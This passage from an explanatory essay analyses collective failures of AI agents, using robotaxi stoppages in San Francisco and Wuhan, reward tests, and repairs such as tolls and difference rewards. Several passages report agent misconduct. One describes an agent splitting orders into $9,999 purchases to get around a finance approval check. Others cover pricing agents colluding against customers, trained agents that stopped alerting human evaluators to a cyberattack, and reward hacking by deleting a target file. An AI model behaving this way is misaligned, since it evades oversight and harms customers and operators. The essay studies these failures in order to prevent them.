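Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, rejected the assistants' advice, or sent more requests than the assistants could handle. Waymo's account supports the third. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

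### One question and 800 questions

Asking an assistant for help is sensible for a single car. Waymo's assistants usually answer promptly, so the car waits only briefly, and asking may prevent a crash. While the assistants have time to spare, the question has almost no effect on other cars. Once a queue forms, though, every question lengthens the wait for all the cars that ask after it.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate this effect with real figures. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

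A fleet has 800 cars. Each normally asks for help once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 600. During a blackout, each moving car asks four times an hour. A car waiting for an answer stays where it is and doesn't ask again.

If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 3,200 requests an hour. But cars start to wait, and only the others send new requests. With W cars waiting, the queue grows by

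4(800 − W) − 600

cars an hour. It stops growing at W = 650. The 150 cars still moving then send 600 requests an hour, which is exactly what the staff can answer. Each car drives for 15 minutes on average, waits 65 minutes for an answer, and then repeats the cycle.

The queue builds up quickly. After t hours, it contains 650(1 − e⁻⁴ᵗ) cars, which is 411 after 15 minutes and 638 after an hour. It takes much longer to clear. Even if the power returns and the cars go back to requesting help once every two hours, the staff need nearly two hours to catch up, because new requests keep arriving.

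A real jam could be worse, because an answer doesn't help a car that is stuck behind another one, and Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If a third of the answers went to blocked cars, which then had to ask again, only 400 answers an hour would be useful and only 100 cars would keep moving. Smith suggests that companies may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their systems treat each car as independent.

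### Why small outages gave no warning

Now suppose the blackout affects only 50 of the 800 cars. Those 50 send 200 requests an hour and the other 750 send 375, for a total of 575, just below the 600 that the staff can answer. A car may wait a few minutes when several requests arrive together, but no lasting backlog forms.

The table shows what happens in larger blackouts if the staff answer requests in the order they arrive.

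| Cars in the blackout | Requests per hour if no car had to wait | Average wait (minutes) | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 575 | no lasting backlog | no lasting backlog |
| 100 | 750 | 7 | 72 |
| 200 | 1,100 | 20 | 200 |
| 400 | 1,800 | 39 | 385 |
| 800 | 3,200 | 65 | 650 |

A lasting backlog first appears when an outage affects 58 cars. A company could have many separate 50-car outages and conclude after each one that its cars and staff had coped well, which is a reason to test at the scale of the whole fleet. The backlog also delays cars outside the blackout. When 200 cars are in the affected area, the queue for support also holds 200 cars, 86 of which are outside the area with unrelated requests.

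Waymo's experience fits this pattern. In its blog post, the company explains that it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they worked well in smaller outages. The quiet first hours on 20 December also fit, because requests can rise for a long time without visible effect as long as staff can keep up.

### If the cars had known about the queue

The jam in the example seems to happen because each car ignores the delay it causes others. To see how much of the jam this explains, suppose that a car can cross safely without an answer but will wait up to five minutes for one. The five-minute figure is also invented.

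If selfish cars could see the length of the queue, they would ask for support only when the wait was below five minutes, and none would choose to wait 65 minutes. At equilibrium, they would ask on one in five of the occasions when they now do, with 750 cars moving and 50 waiting. Most of the jam would disappear without any car becoming less selfish. The jam arises mainly because the company chose a policy that works when answers are prompt, and the cars keep following it when answers are slow.

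The last 50 cars are waiting because each car decides whether to ask for help without counting the delay to others. At the selfish equilibrium, the staff's help has no net value, because each car waits five minutes for an answer that is worth five minutes to it. If the cars asked slightly less often, on just under 19 per cent of occasions, the staff could answer almost as many questions with hardly any queue.

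Each of the agents that flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests could get ahead by sending requests more often, but a robotaxi gains nothing by joining an hour-long queue.

If the cars can't safely cross without an answer, they can't ask less often, so the company has to take cars off the road. In the example, the staff can support 150 cars in the blackout, so a fleet of 150 would do as much driving as the fleet of 800, and the other 650 cars would be in a depot instead of stopped at intersections. But the company would have to act quickly. Waymo decided to suspend service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and in the example, more than 630 cars would have stopped by then.

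### What Waymo changed and what the city disputed

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars have more context and send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that cars at dark signals no longer need to contact remote assistance at all in a regionwide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

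In the example, reducing requests would be much cheaper than hiring enough staff. To keep all 800 cars moving, the company would have to answer more than five times as many requests per hour, or each car would have to ask at most 0.75 times an hour instead of four. But Waymo's change removes a check that the company once considered prudent, and it covers only dark signals. An earthquake could give hundreds of cars another reason to ask for help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

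The surge in requests also slowed the hotline that Waymo runs for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, which angered city officials. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told the hearing that her staff had called it 31 times and had once spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, also quotes the hearing's sponsor, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Waymo's representatives apologised and accepted responsibility for the poor communication.

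The two sides disagreed on other points. Carroll said problems with the cars had begun "almost immediately", whereas Waymo dates them to about 5 p.m. She complained that emergency workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move. The company told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. Mahmood wanted Waymo to hire more staff and be able to call in many more during an emergency.

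Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA. The worldwide figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars work out to about 43 cars per assistant, but they don't show how many requests the assistants could answer on the night of the blackout. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how large an outage the current system could withstand.

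### The cars that stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's count of 100 or more. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

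A system failure is a different problem from an overload, though the streets in Wuhan may have looked much as they did in San Francisco. If San Francisco had had only one robotaxi that day, the car would probably have received a prompt answer and driven on. In Wuhan, if a technical fault disabled the cars, a lone car would have stopped as well, because a shared fault can stop every car in a fleet of any size. An overload depends on the size of the fleet. In the invented example, a fleet of 150 cars has no lasting backlog, and each car beyond 150 adds one to the number waiting.

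The two problems also need different solutions. Engineers can correct a common fault or add a backup system. In an overload, every part may be working as designed, so the company has to change how often the cars request help, how many cars are on the road or how much help is available.

Investigators have published little about what went wrong in Wuhan. City officials promised in April to publish their findings, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on the service's partial return. One passenger recalled customer service saying that the network had failed.

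A Chinese-language commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and then stopped where they were, as their safety policy required. This is not an official finding. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected something similar, and thought the designers of this "safe stop" might not have considered how it would affect traffic if many cars stopped at once.

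If they are right, the event in Wuhan was partly a collective failure after all. The fault would have stopped even a lone car, but that would not have blocked a city's traffic, as 100 cars stopped on main roads can. Shared support may also have run short. According to the commentary, the emergency buttons and in-car phones did not bring effective help, and passengers had to rely on the traffic police. Nobody has published the cause of the cloud failure, which could itself have been an overload.

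China's regulators responded by halting new permits for driverless cars. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan. Regulators began issuing permits again in some cities after completing an industry review in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In August, Baidu's cars returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan.

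A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require self-driving cars to cope on their own when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This could limit both kinds of stoppage, because a car that can clear an intersection without outside help would not block it during a cloud failure or while waiting in a long queue for an answer.

### Later stoppages in San Francisco

Waymo's cars have blocked traffic in San Francisco again since the blackout. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some ran out of charge on 4 July 2026. An empty battery would also stop a lone car, so this is evidence of a collective failure only if the cars ran low because they were competing for chargers or stuck in jams that other robotaxis helped cause.

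*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November several cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and that Waymo paused its service in the city. Deep water would also stop a single car. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, adds in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* that Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before the pause.

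## How this differs from a misspecified reward

A badly written reward can spoil the behaviour of a single agent. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) mentions two faults that one copy of a program is enough to reveal: one program returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and another deleted the file containing the target output.

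Other rewards work well for the user until many agents act on them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This suits the user perfectly, but if every diner had such an assistant, the first few would take all the tables and everyone else would have to wait for cancellations.

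An operator who sees only a poor result can't tell which kind of fault caused it. Four tests help.

### Run one agent alone, then add copies

If an agent does badly alone, the fault lies in its reward, training or equipment. If it does well alone but worse as copies join it, the likely cause is how the copies interact. Some slowdown is unavoidable when more agents share the same resources, so the fair comparison is with the best result the same number of agents could achieve.

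At the depot with two chargers, a lone robot that uses the fast charger finishes in 10 minutes. Two copies average 15 minutes and three average 20, and no other arrangement would be faster, so a developer who tested up to three robots would find nothing wrong. Four copies average 25 minutes when they could average 22.5, and ten average 55 when they could average 45.

The developer has to observe the agents both alone and together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, point out that observing the agents in one setting doesn't reveal how well they would do in the other.

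A reward can be flawed even if a single agent gets good results with it. Manheim describes a measure that tracks the real goal up to a limit but becomes misleading beyond it. Suppose fishing crews in separate regions earn a reward for each season's catch. This reward is flawed even for a single crew because it ignores whether the fish survive, but one crew can't catch enough to endanger them. Together, the crews reduce the population below the level from which it can recover.

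### Let one agent deviate

In the second test, the developer keeps the rest of the fleet fixed, lets one agent do whatever earns it the most reward, and records the effect on that agent and on the others.

If an agent gains by switching alone, the fleet was not at an equilibrium. When all ten robots use the fast charger, one that switches cuts its expected finishing time from 55 minutes to 30, and the average for the other nine falls from 55 to 50. A selfish robot would therefore switch, so selfishness can't explain the crowding.

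If no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, the main evidence about the cause is how such a change would affect the others. At the symmetric equilibrium, a robot that moves to the slow charger loses nothing and saves the others time, so the robots' rewards leave out the delay they cause one another. If no change by a single agent would help the group either, several agents must change together to improve the result.

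A deviating agent can gain at the others' expense even when the fleet is doing as well as a shared policy allows, so its gain is not always a sign of trouble. If nine robots run the best shared policy and the tenth always uses the fast charger, the tenth gains 1.9 minutes and the others lose 1.9 minutes in total.

Sourbut and colleagues turn this test into a score. An agent scores 1 if it plays a best response to the others and 0 if it does as badly as possible given what they do. A robot that always uses the fast charger scores 1 when it is alone. With the same policy and reward, it scores 0 among nine copies of itself, because the fast charger is then the worse of its two options.

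### Give every agent the total welfare as its reward

The developer then replaces each agent's reward with the total for all agents and finds the best policy again. If the loss disappears, the old reward left out harm to other agents. If the loss remains, the agents may be unable to take different roles, or training may have stopped at a poor joint policy. The robots at the symmetric equilibrium are 3.75 minutes from the joint optimum, and the new reward recovers 0.56 minutes of that gap.

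If the total reward rises while the real result gets worse, that indicates a misspecified reward, because adding up many copies of a misleading measure produces a misleading total. For example, the fishing crews would still destroy the fish population if each were rewarded for the season's combined catch.

Retraining can give the wrong answer in both directions. The altruistic vehicles in Csömör made traffic slower, probably because they learned badly, and a delay penalty helped ten learners even though their selfish equilibrium was already optimal. Calculating the equilibrium and the optimum is safer than retraining when the problem is small enough.

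### Keep the policy and regroup the inputs

The last test changes only whether the agents receive the same information. Suppose each charger robot reads a random number between 0 and 1 and uses the fast charger if the number is below 0.806. If every robot has its own number, the fleet averages 48.2 minutes. If all ten share one number, the fleet averages 76.4 minutes, because about one time in five they all queue at the slow charger. Each robot uses the fast charger equally often in both cases, so the extra 28 minutes come entirely from the robots acting alike.

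The full set of inputs should stay the same and only their grouping should change, because new inputs could affect the agents in other ways. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a small change in a prompt's wording can alter how a whole group behaves. They also recommend repeating every simulation, since language models' outputs vary from run to run.

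If regrouping makes no difference, identical reactions may still be the cause, because some agents ignore a private number, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

On Pigou's two roads, a lone car does well and no driver gains by leaving the crowd. Rewarding drivers for reducing total travel time would shorten the average trip, so the cause of the long trips is that each driver ignores the delay it adds for others. When nine language-model agents sent their jobs to the same server, any one of them would have gained by switching. Regrouping the random numbers also helped GPT-6.1 Sol's groups, so the cause of the pile-up was the agents' identical reactions.

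### Is a missing cost simply a reward error?

A critic could object that a fleet's designer is responsible for the whole fleet, so a reward that omits the delay each robot causes the others is misspecified. Manheim quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who similarly attributes failures of this sort to "errors in specifying the objective, period".

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment, which helps in assessing the objection. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, which includes everyone the system affects. Externalities account for the difference between the two.

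If one company owns all ten robots, that company bears every delay. It wanted a short average time for the fleet but gave each robot a goal other than that one. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the company failed to convey its own goal to its agents, which is an ordinary failure of direct alignment. The objection is therefore correct for externalities within one designer's fleet.

Such an error is still unusual because it depends on the size of the fleet. The selfish reward leads to the best shared policy with up to three robots, but adding a fourth makes the reward wrong even though it hasn't changed.

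The missing term can also be tiny compared with the damage. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If both name 100, either can gain by naming 99, then the other gains by naming 98, and so on down to 2. The players' interests are almost identical, yet at equilibrium each gets 2 instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that the loss can approach the whole range of possible welfare even as the agents' preferences become almost the same.

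The objection is weaker when each agent serves a different person. Suppose two assistants earn their users 100 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if neither does. If only one cooperates, its user gets 0 and the other user gets 101. Defecting earns an assistant's own user one more point whatever the other assistant does, so both defect and both users end up with 1. Each assistant has done what its user wanted, and neither reward contains a mistake.

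A company that supplied both assistants could foresee this and reward them for the users' combined welfare. But each assistant would then sometimes act against its own user, who might prefer a more selfish assistant. The company would also have to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Sourbut and colleagues show that even perfectly capable agents, each perfectly aligned with its own user, may weigh the users differently than society would.

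Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups agree on fewer goals and that societies accept some externalities, such as the losses that competing firms cause one another. They therefore look mainly to norms, laws and taxes to settle the resulting conflicts. A company can correct a reward that misstates its own goal, but when its customers want different things, there is no agreed goal for the reward to match.

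The objection that the reward is misspecified fails when the agents have a common payoff. The reward already equals the total, so there is no missing penalty to add. The two warehouse robots stuck on the old traffic plan both lose 40 seconds if only one switches to the new plan, and the reward correctly reflects this loss.

Adding a bonus to the reward could have led the robots to the new plan, but the bonus would have to exceed 40 for a robot that switches alone. Two robots blocking each other would then score higher than two robots passing smoothly on the old plan, which is the opposite of what the owner wants. If every reward that leads to a poor result counts as misspecified, the word also covers failures of training and no longer identifies what needs repair.

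### Collusion, sabotage and common faults

Agents can also harm people by cooperating with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, such as pricing programs that keep prices high at customers' expense. Such programs can learn to do this even if no developer intended it.

Collusion differs from a collective failure in that it raises the agents' total reward. Suppose the agents in a prisoner's dilemma are two shops, and cooperating means charging high prices. Cooperation raises the shops' total, but customers pay for the increase and would prefer both shops to defect. A test that replaces each agent's reward with the total must therefore include everyone affected in that total, or collusion will count as a success.

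In sabotage, agents with conflicting instructions obstruct each other. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with two agents, one responsible for keeping products available and the other for reducing the money tied up in unsold stock. The first orders three months of extra stock. The second delays the orders, so the first marks them all as "critical". The second then requires approval from the finance chief for any order above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and still has too much of some products and too little of others.

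Removing either agent would end the struggle, but it would not make the other agent's target a good one. An agent rewarded only for availability would buy too much stock even on its own, so this example also contains a misspecified reward.

Copies of one agent can become rivals too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two agents that want the same prize have identical goals in one sense but no common payoff, since only one can win.

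A technical fault shared by a whole fleet, which may have stopped the robotaxis in Wuhan, would also stop a lone agent. Reid and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which five fraud-detection agents built on the same language model all miss the same new scheme. If each agent missed a tenth of frauds independently, all five would miss only one fraud in 100,000. If they share every blind spot, they miss a tenth, as one agent would. The company has less protection than it expected, although adding copies hasn't made anything worse. A shared error becomes a collective failure when many agents acting on it at once do damage that one could not, as when hundreds of trading agents sell on the same false headline.

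### How three classifications divide the failures

Manheim, the Gradient Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation have each classified multi-agent failures, and they draw the lines in different places.

Manheim lists five classes of failure. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In a coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. The other three involve an opponent that exploits another agent's weaknesses, feeds it false or filtered information, or takes control of the system it runs on.

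Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, consider only agents controlled by one organisation. Their six classes of failure are cascading errors, poor communication, monoculture collapse, conformity bias, deficient theory of mind and mixed motives. Conformity bias means that agents persuade one another of a mistake, whereas in monoculture collapse they share the mistake from the start. Deficient theory of mind means that an agent misjudges what the others know or will do.

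The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination occurs between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where people want the agents to compete. Seven risk factors, such as feedback loops, can contribute to any of these. The report leaves out risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

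The table shows where some typical cases fit best.

| Case | Manheim | Reid and colleagues | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore the costs they cause one another | Accidental steering or coordination failure | Mixed motives | Conflict |
| Agents with the same goal get in one another's way | Coordination failure | Poor communication or deficient theory of mind | Miscoordination |
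| All copies share a blind spot | No class | Monoculture collapse | A risk factor |
| Agents profit together at others' expense | No class | Mixed motives | Collusion |
| One agent exploits another | One of the three classes with an opponent | Mixed motives | Conflict |

The word "collusion" also varies in meaning. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses it only for agents that coordinate to get around safety constraints.

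The deepest disagreement is about causes. Manheim attributes all five classes to agents whose models of the world don't fully account for other agents. That fits one of his examples, in which two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. But the drivers on Pigou's roads can predict one another perfectly and still all take the narrow road. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that Manheim's approach explains only some failures, and Pigou's example supports this.

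Sorting by incentives has its own weakness, because it can give the same problem two labels. The ten charger robots have different goals, so their loss counts as conflict, although selfishness explains little of it. If their owner rewards them for the fleet's average instead, the remaining loss counts as miscoordination, but the robots still can't take different roles.

The agents that crowded onto one server failed because they acted alike, but agents can also miscoordinate because they act differently. In an experiment for *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. The researchers trained one on US rules, which require drivers to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old,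 so these failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but says conflict and collusion may get worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly calls miscoordination a "proper failure" that technical standards can reduce, and attributes conflict and collusion to agents maximising their own utility.

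The two-server experiment gives some reason to be cautious about miscoordination, since even the models that reasoned before answering crowded onto one server. But those agents couldn't communicate, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that coordination will remain difficult where messages are too slow or costly.

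## Ways to prevent collective failure, and what each costs

A repair recovers only the part of the loss whose cause it addresses. Suppose each of the ten charger robots faced a penalty equivalent to 10 minutes for using the fast charger. A selfish robot would then compare 20 + 45q with 165 − 135q, and at equilibrium it would choose the fast charger with probability 0.806. That is the best shared policy, so the penalty recovers the 0.56 minutes the robots lose by ignoring their effects on one another. The other 3.19 minutes of loss remain because the robots still can't take different roles.

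Assigned roles would recover both losses at the depot, but they would fail on Pigou's two roads, because every driver assigned to the wide road could save almost half an hour by disobeying.

### A toll equal to the delay

If x drivers use a road and each needs a time t(x), their total time is x·t(x). One more driver raises the total by its derivative,

t(x) + x·t′(x).

The first term is the new driver's own travel time, which a selfish driver already considers. The second is the delay the new driver causes everyone else on the road, and a marginal-cost toll charges the driver exactly that amount.

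With this toll on every road, a route costs a driver as much as the trip adds to everyone's total time. At equilibrium no driver can find a cheaper route, so moving a few drivers can't reduce the total time. If x·t(x) curves upwards on every road, as it does on Pigou's narrow road, moving many drivers can't reduce it either.

Pigou's narrow road takes x hours, so t′ = 1 and the toll is worth x hours. The wide road always takes an hour and has no toll. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when x + x = 1, so half of them take each road and the average trip falls from an hour to the optimal 45 minutes. For Braess's commuters, the same rule sets a toll worth T/100 minutes on each of the two roads that slow down with traffic. It would send 500 drivers over the shortcut, the number that makes the average trip shortest.

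But drivers gain nothing if the operator keeps the money. On the narrow road they spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half-hour, and on the wide road they still spend an hour. The toll raises the equivalent of 15 minutes per driver on average, and returning it in equal shares would leave everyone as well off as if they had made a free 45-minute trip. A designer of software agents can avoid the problem by subtracting the toll from the training reward, so that no money changes hands.

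The designer also has to know how steeply delay rises with traffic. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, the correct toll is about 55 minutes, which would cut the average trip from 60 minutes to 17. The half-hour toll that was correct for the original road would cut it only to 32.

### Rewards for the difference an agent makes

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, treat tolls as a special case of giving agents new goals. They propose what researchers now call a difference reward, which is total welfare with the agent minus total welfare without it:

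Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ.

Agent i can't affect G₋ᵢ, because that term leaves the agent out. Any change in its behaviour therefore changes its difference reward Dᵢ and G by the same amount, so it can't raise its reward by harming the group. Removing one driver from a road saves that driver's time and the delay that driver causes others, so the difference reward already includes the toll. The difference reward also applies to problems without roads or prices.

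A designer could give every agent the total, G, which is equally well aligned. But G also changes with everything the other agents do, so each agent has trouble detecting its own effect. Subtracting G₋ᵢ removes much of this noise.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) measured the benefit in a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, a value that peaks at six visitors. The table shows typical results after 2,000 weeks.

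| Each agent's reward | Value of the week to the group |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |
| The total for all seven nights | 6.01 |
| The difference it made to the total | 13.05 |

Agents rewarded with the total eventually reached the optimum, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards. Their reward also required attendance figures for all seven nights, while a difference reward required only the figure for the agent's own night.

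The optimal solution was very unequal. Six agents went on each of six nights, and the other 132 crowded into the seventh, which was then worth almost nothing. This inequality may be acceptable if the agents are parts of one machine, but not if each represents a person.

To calculate a difference reward, a designer needs a formula for total welfare, a record of what every agent did, and an estimate of which events each agent influenced. Wolpert and Tumer delete those events from the record and recompute the total, without simulating what would have happened instead. If the estimate leaves out something important, the reward is no longer exactly aligned with total welfare. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that, more generally, rewards usually can't be both perfectly aligned with total welfare and completely free of noise from other agents.

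Wolpert and Tumer tested the method on simulated computer networks of five to 18 routers. In one network, an extra link raised the average cost per packet from 66.5 to 73.0 when each router used the shortest path, as in Braess's paradox. When the routers learned from difference rewards, the same link lowered the cost from 66.7 to 64.5. But a calculation with full knowledge of the network made about half of the learning routers' decisions. Without it, they did about as well as shortest-path routing in this network and worse in a larger one.

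### Self-driving cars that count other people's delays

In October 2026, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested this kind of reward on simulated road networks from Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. Human drivers first learned their routes over 300 days. Self-driving cars then replaced some of them and trained for 10,000 days, while the remaining humans kept their habits. Each car's reward was

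−(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to all other vehicles).

To calculate how much each car delayed others, the researchers reran the day without it, as in the group's earlier study with ten learning vehicles. The table gives the travel time saved in Ingolstadt when 40 per cent of vehicles were self-driving, compared with the all-human period.

| Reward | Human drivers (%) | Self-driving cars (%) | All traffic (%) |
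|---|---|---|---|
| Own time only (β = 0) | −1.66 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Delay to others included (β = 0.1) | −1.06 | 3.79 | 0.88 |
| Delay included only for the 40% of cars with most influence | −1.25 | 3.78 | 0.76 |

Counting the delay removed about a third of the human drivers' loss, which was clearly more than the variation between the three runs. The gains for self-driving cars and for traffic as a whole were not clearly larger than that variation. The effects in Provins went in the same direction.

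Raising the penalty further, to β = 0.2, helped human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points but set back the self-driving cars by 1.3 points and traffic as a whole by 0.5. In theory, the increase should not have done harm, since β = 1 corresponds to the full toll, at which the best overall result is an equilibrium. The cars therefore probably had trouble learning from the penalty, which adds up small changes in the travel times of a thousand other vehicles. A similar penalty had helped the ten vehicles learn, so its effect on training may depend on the size of the network.

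The calculation also takes a lot of computation. With 414 self-driving cars and 10,000 days, it requires 4.14 million extra simulations. Penalising only the 40 per cent of cars that most influence traffic reduced this to about 2.5 million, including the 800,000 needed to identify those cars.

When only the most influential 10 per cent of self-driving cars had the penalty, their trips became 0.18 per cent slower than in the all-human period, while the other self-driving cars saved 4.21 per cent of their travel time. A company that owns the whole fleet can accept this difference, but someone buying a single car would have reason to prefer one without the penalty.

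### One reward for the whole team

When agents belong to one team, the designer can give each agent the team's total reward, but the agents may still settle on a poor joint policy, as the warehouse robots did.

In November 2026, Zarov, Course and colleagues tried the approach with language models (*Avalon-M1*). One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run the same model, share files and communicate through a message board. In training, every agent receives the same credit for the team's result, with no estimate of who contributed what.

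Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The trained model scored higher with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Most of the specialists' advantage came from doing more work. A single agent allowed to write as much text recovered about four fifths of it, but took about three times as long.

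Zarov and colleagues also tested the model in games outside its training. In a public goods game, agents contributed about half of their money at training step 50, 81 per cent at step 100 and 31 per cent at step 150. Contributions recovered to 50 to 53 per cent by the end. When the agents could punish one another, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent throughout.

Another game, the stag hunt, resembles the warehouse robots' choice between two plans. Each of eight agents could take a guaranteed four tokens or join a hunt that yielded more but succeeded only if at least six took part. The share who joined fell from 98 to 56 per cent during training. If the others each join independently 56 per cent of the time, an agent will find the five partners it needs in only about a third of games, so when some agents play safe, the rest have a reason to do the same.

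The agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payment and the risk that others would not join, but their stated reasons did not become more selfish. A team reward therefore doesn't ensure that a model will cooperate when cooperation depends on trust. The games show how behaviour changed during training, but not that the shared reward caused the change.

A total also leaves out anything the designer forgets to include. In one safety test, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It never took part, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77 per cent at step 50 to zero by the end of training. Zarov and colleagues suggest this may be because training never rewarded reporting to people outside the team, but they did not test that explanation.

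### Three volunteers out of five

When agents fail because they all react alike, random choice is the simplest repair, but it rarely produces an exact number of volunteers.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) studies this in a game called Escape Room. Five agents can each pull a lever, go to a door or stay put. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull it at the same moment, the door opens and every agent at the door earns 10 points. The highest possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two are at the door.

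Agents trained to care about one another could reach a total of 17 points per round, but the same three then pulled the lever every time, losing a point each per round while the other two each gained 10. The researchers then gave each agent a running record of everyone's earnings and gave less weight to further gains by agents already ahead. With these changes, all five took turns leaving, and in one version even the worst-off agent gained 1.27 points per round, but the total fell to about 13.

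The loss came from the number of volunteers. Each agent pulled the lever on the first move with probability 0.35. If they choose independently, the chance of exactly three volunteers is

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18,

and Mohamed and colleagues observed 18 per cent. Even the best probability, 0.6, would produce exactly three volunteers only 35 per cent of the time. The agents still reached about three quarters of the optimum because they had up to five moves in each round.

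More information about past earnings did not recover the loss, even when all the agents shared one accurate record. They needed a way to agree on who should pull the lever each round, such as a rota. If each agent pulls the lever in three rounds out of five and leaves in the other two, the group always reaches 17 and every agent averages 3.4 points.

### Chance, roles or a dispatcher

Private random choice, assigned roles and a central dispatcher all let identical agents act differently, but they have different costs.

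| Method | Communication | Fairness | If something fails | Mean time for the ten robots (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private random choice | None | Equal over time | The other agents carry on | 48.19 |
| Assigned roles | Once, to assign them | The same agents may always bear the cost, unless roles rotate | A missing agent leaves its role empty | 45 |
| Central dispatcher | With every agent, each time | Depends on the dispatcher's rule | The whole fleet can lose coordination | 45 |

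Agents can use private random numbers without exchanging messages, but they have to use them correctly, which only some models did in the server experiment. The probabilities must also suit the size of the group. Agents can also spread their actions over time. This reduced joint selling in the simulated market, but it makes some agents act later than they would like.

Assigned roles work well when the group doesn't change. Suppose robots 1 to 8 always use the fast charger, and one day only robots 1 to 5 arrive. They all queue at the fast charger and average 30 minutes, although sending one of them to the slow charger would reduce the average to 26.

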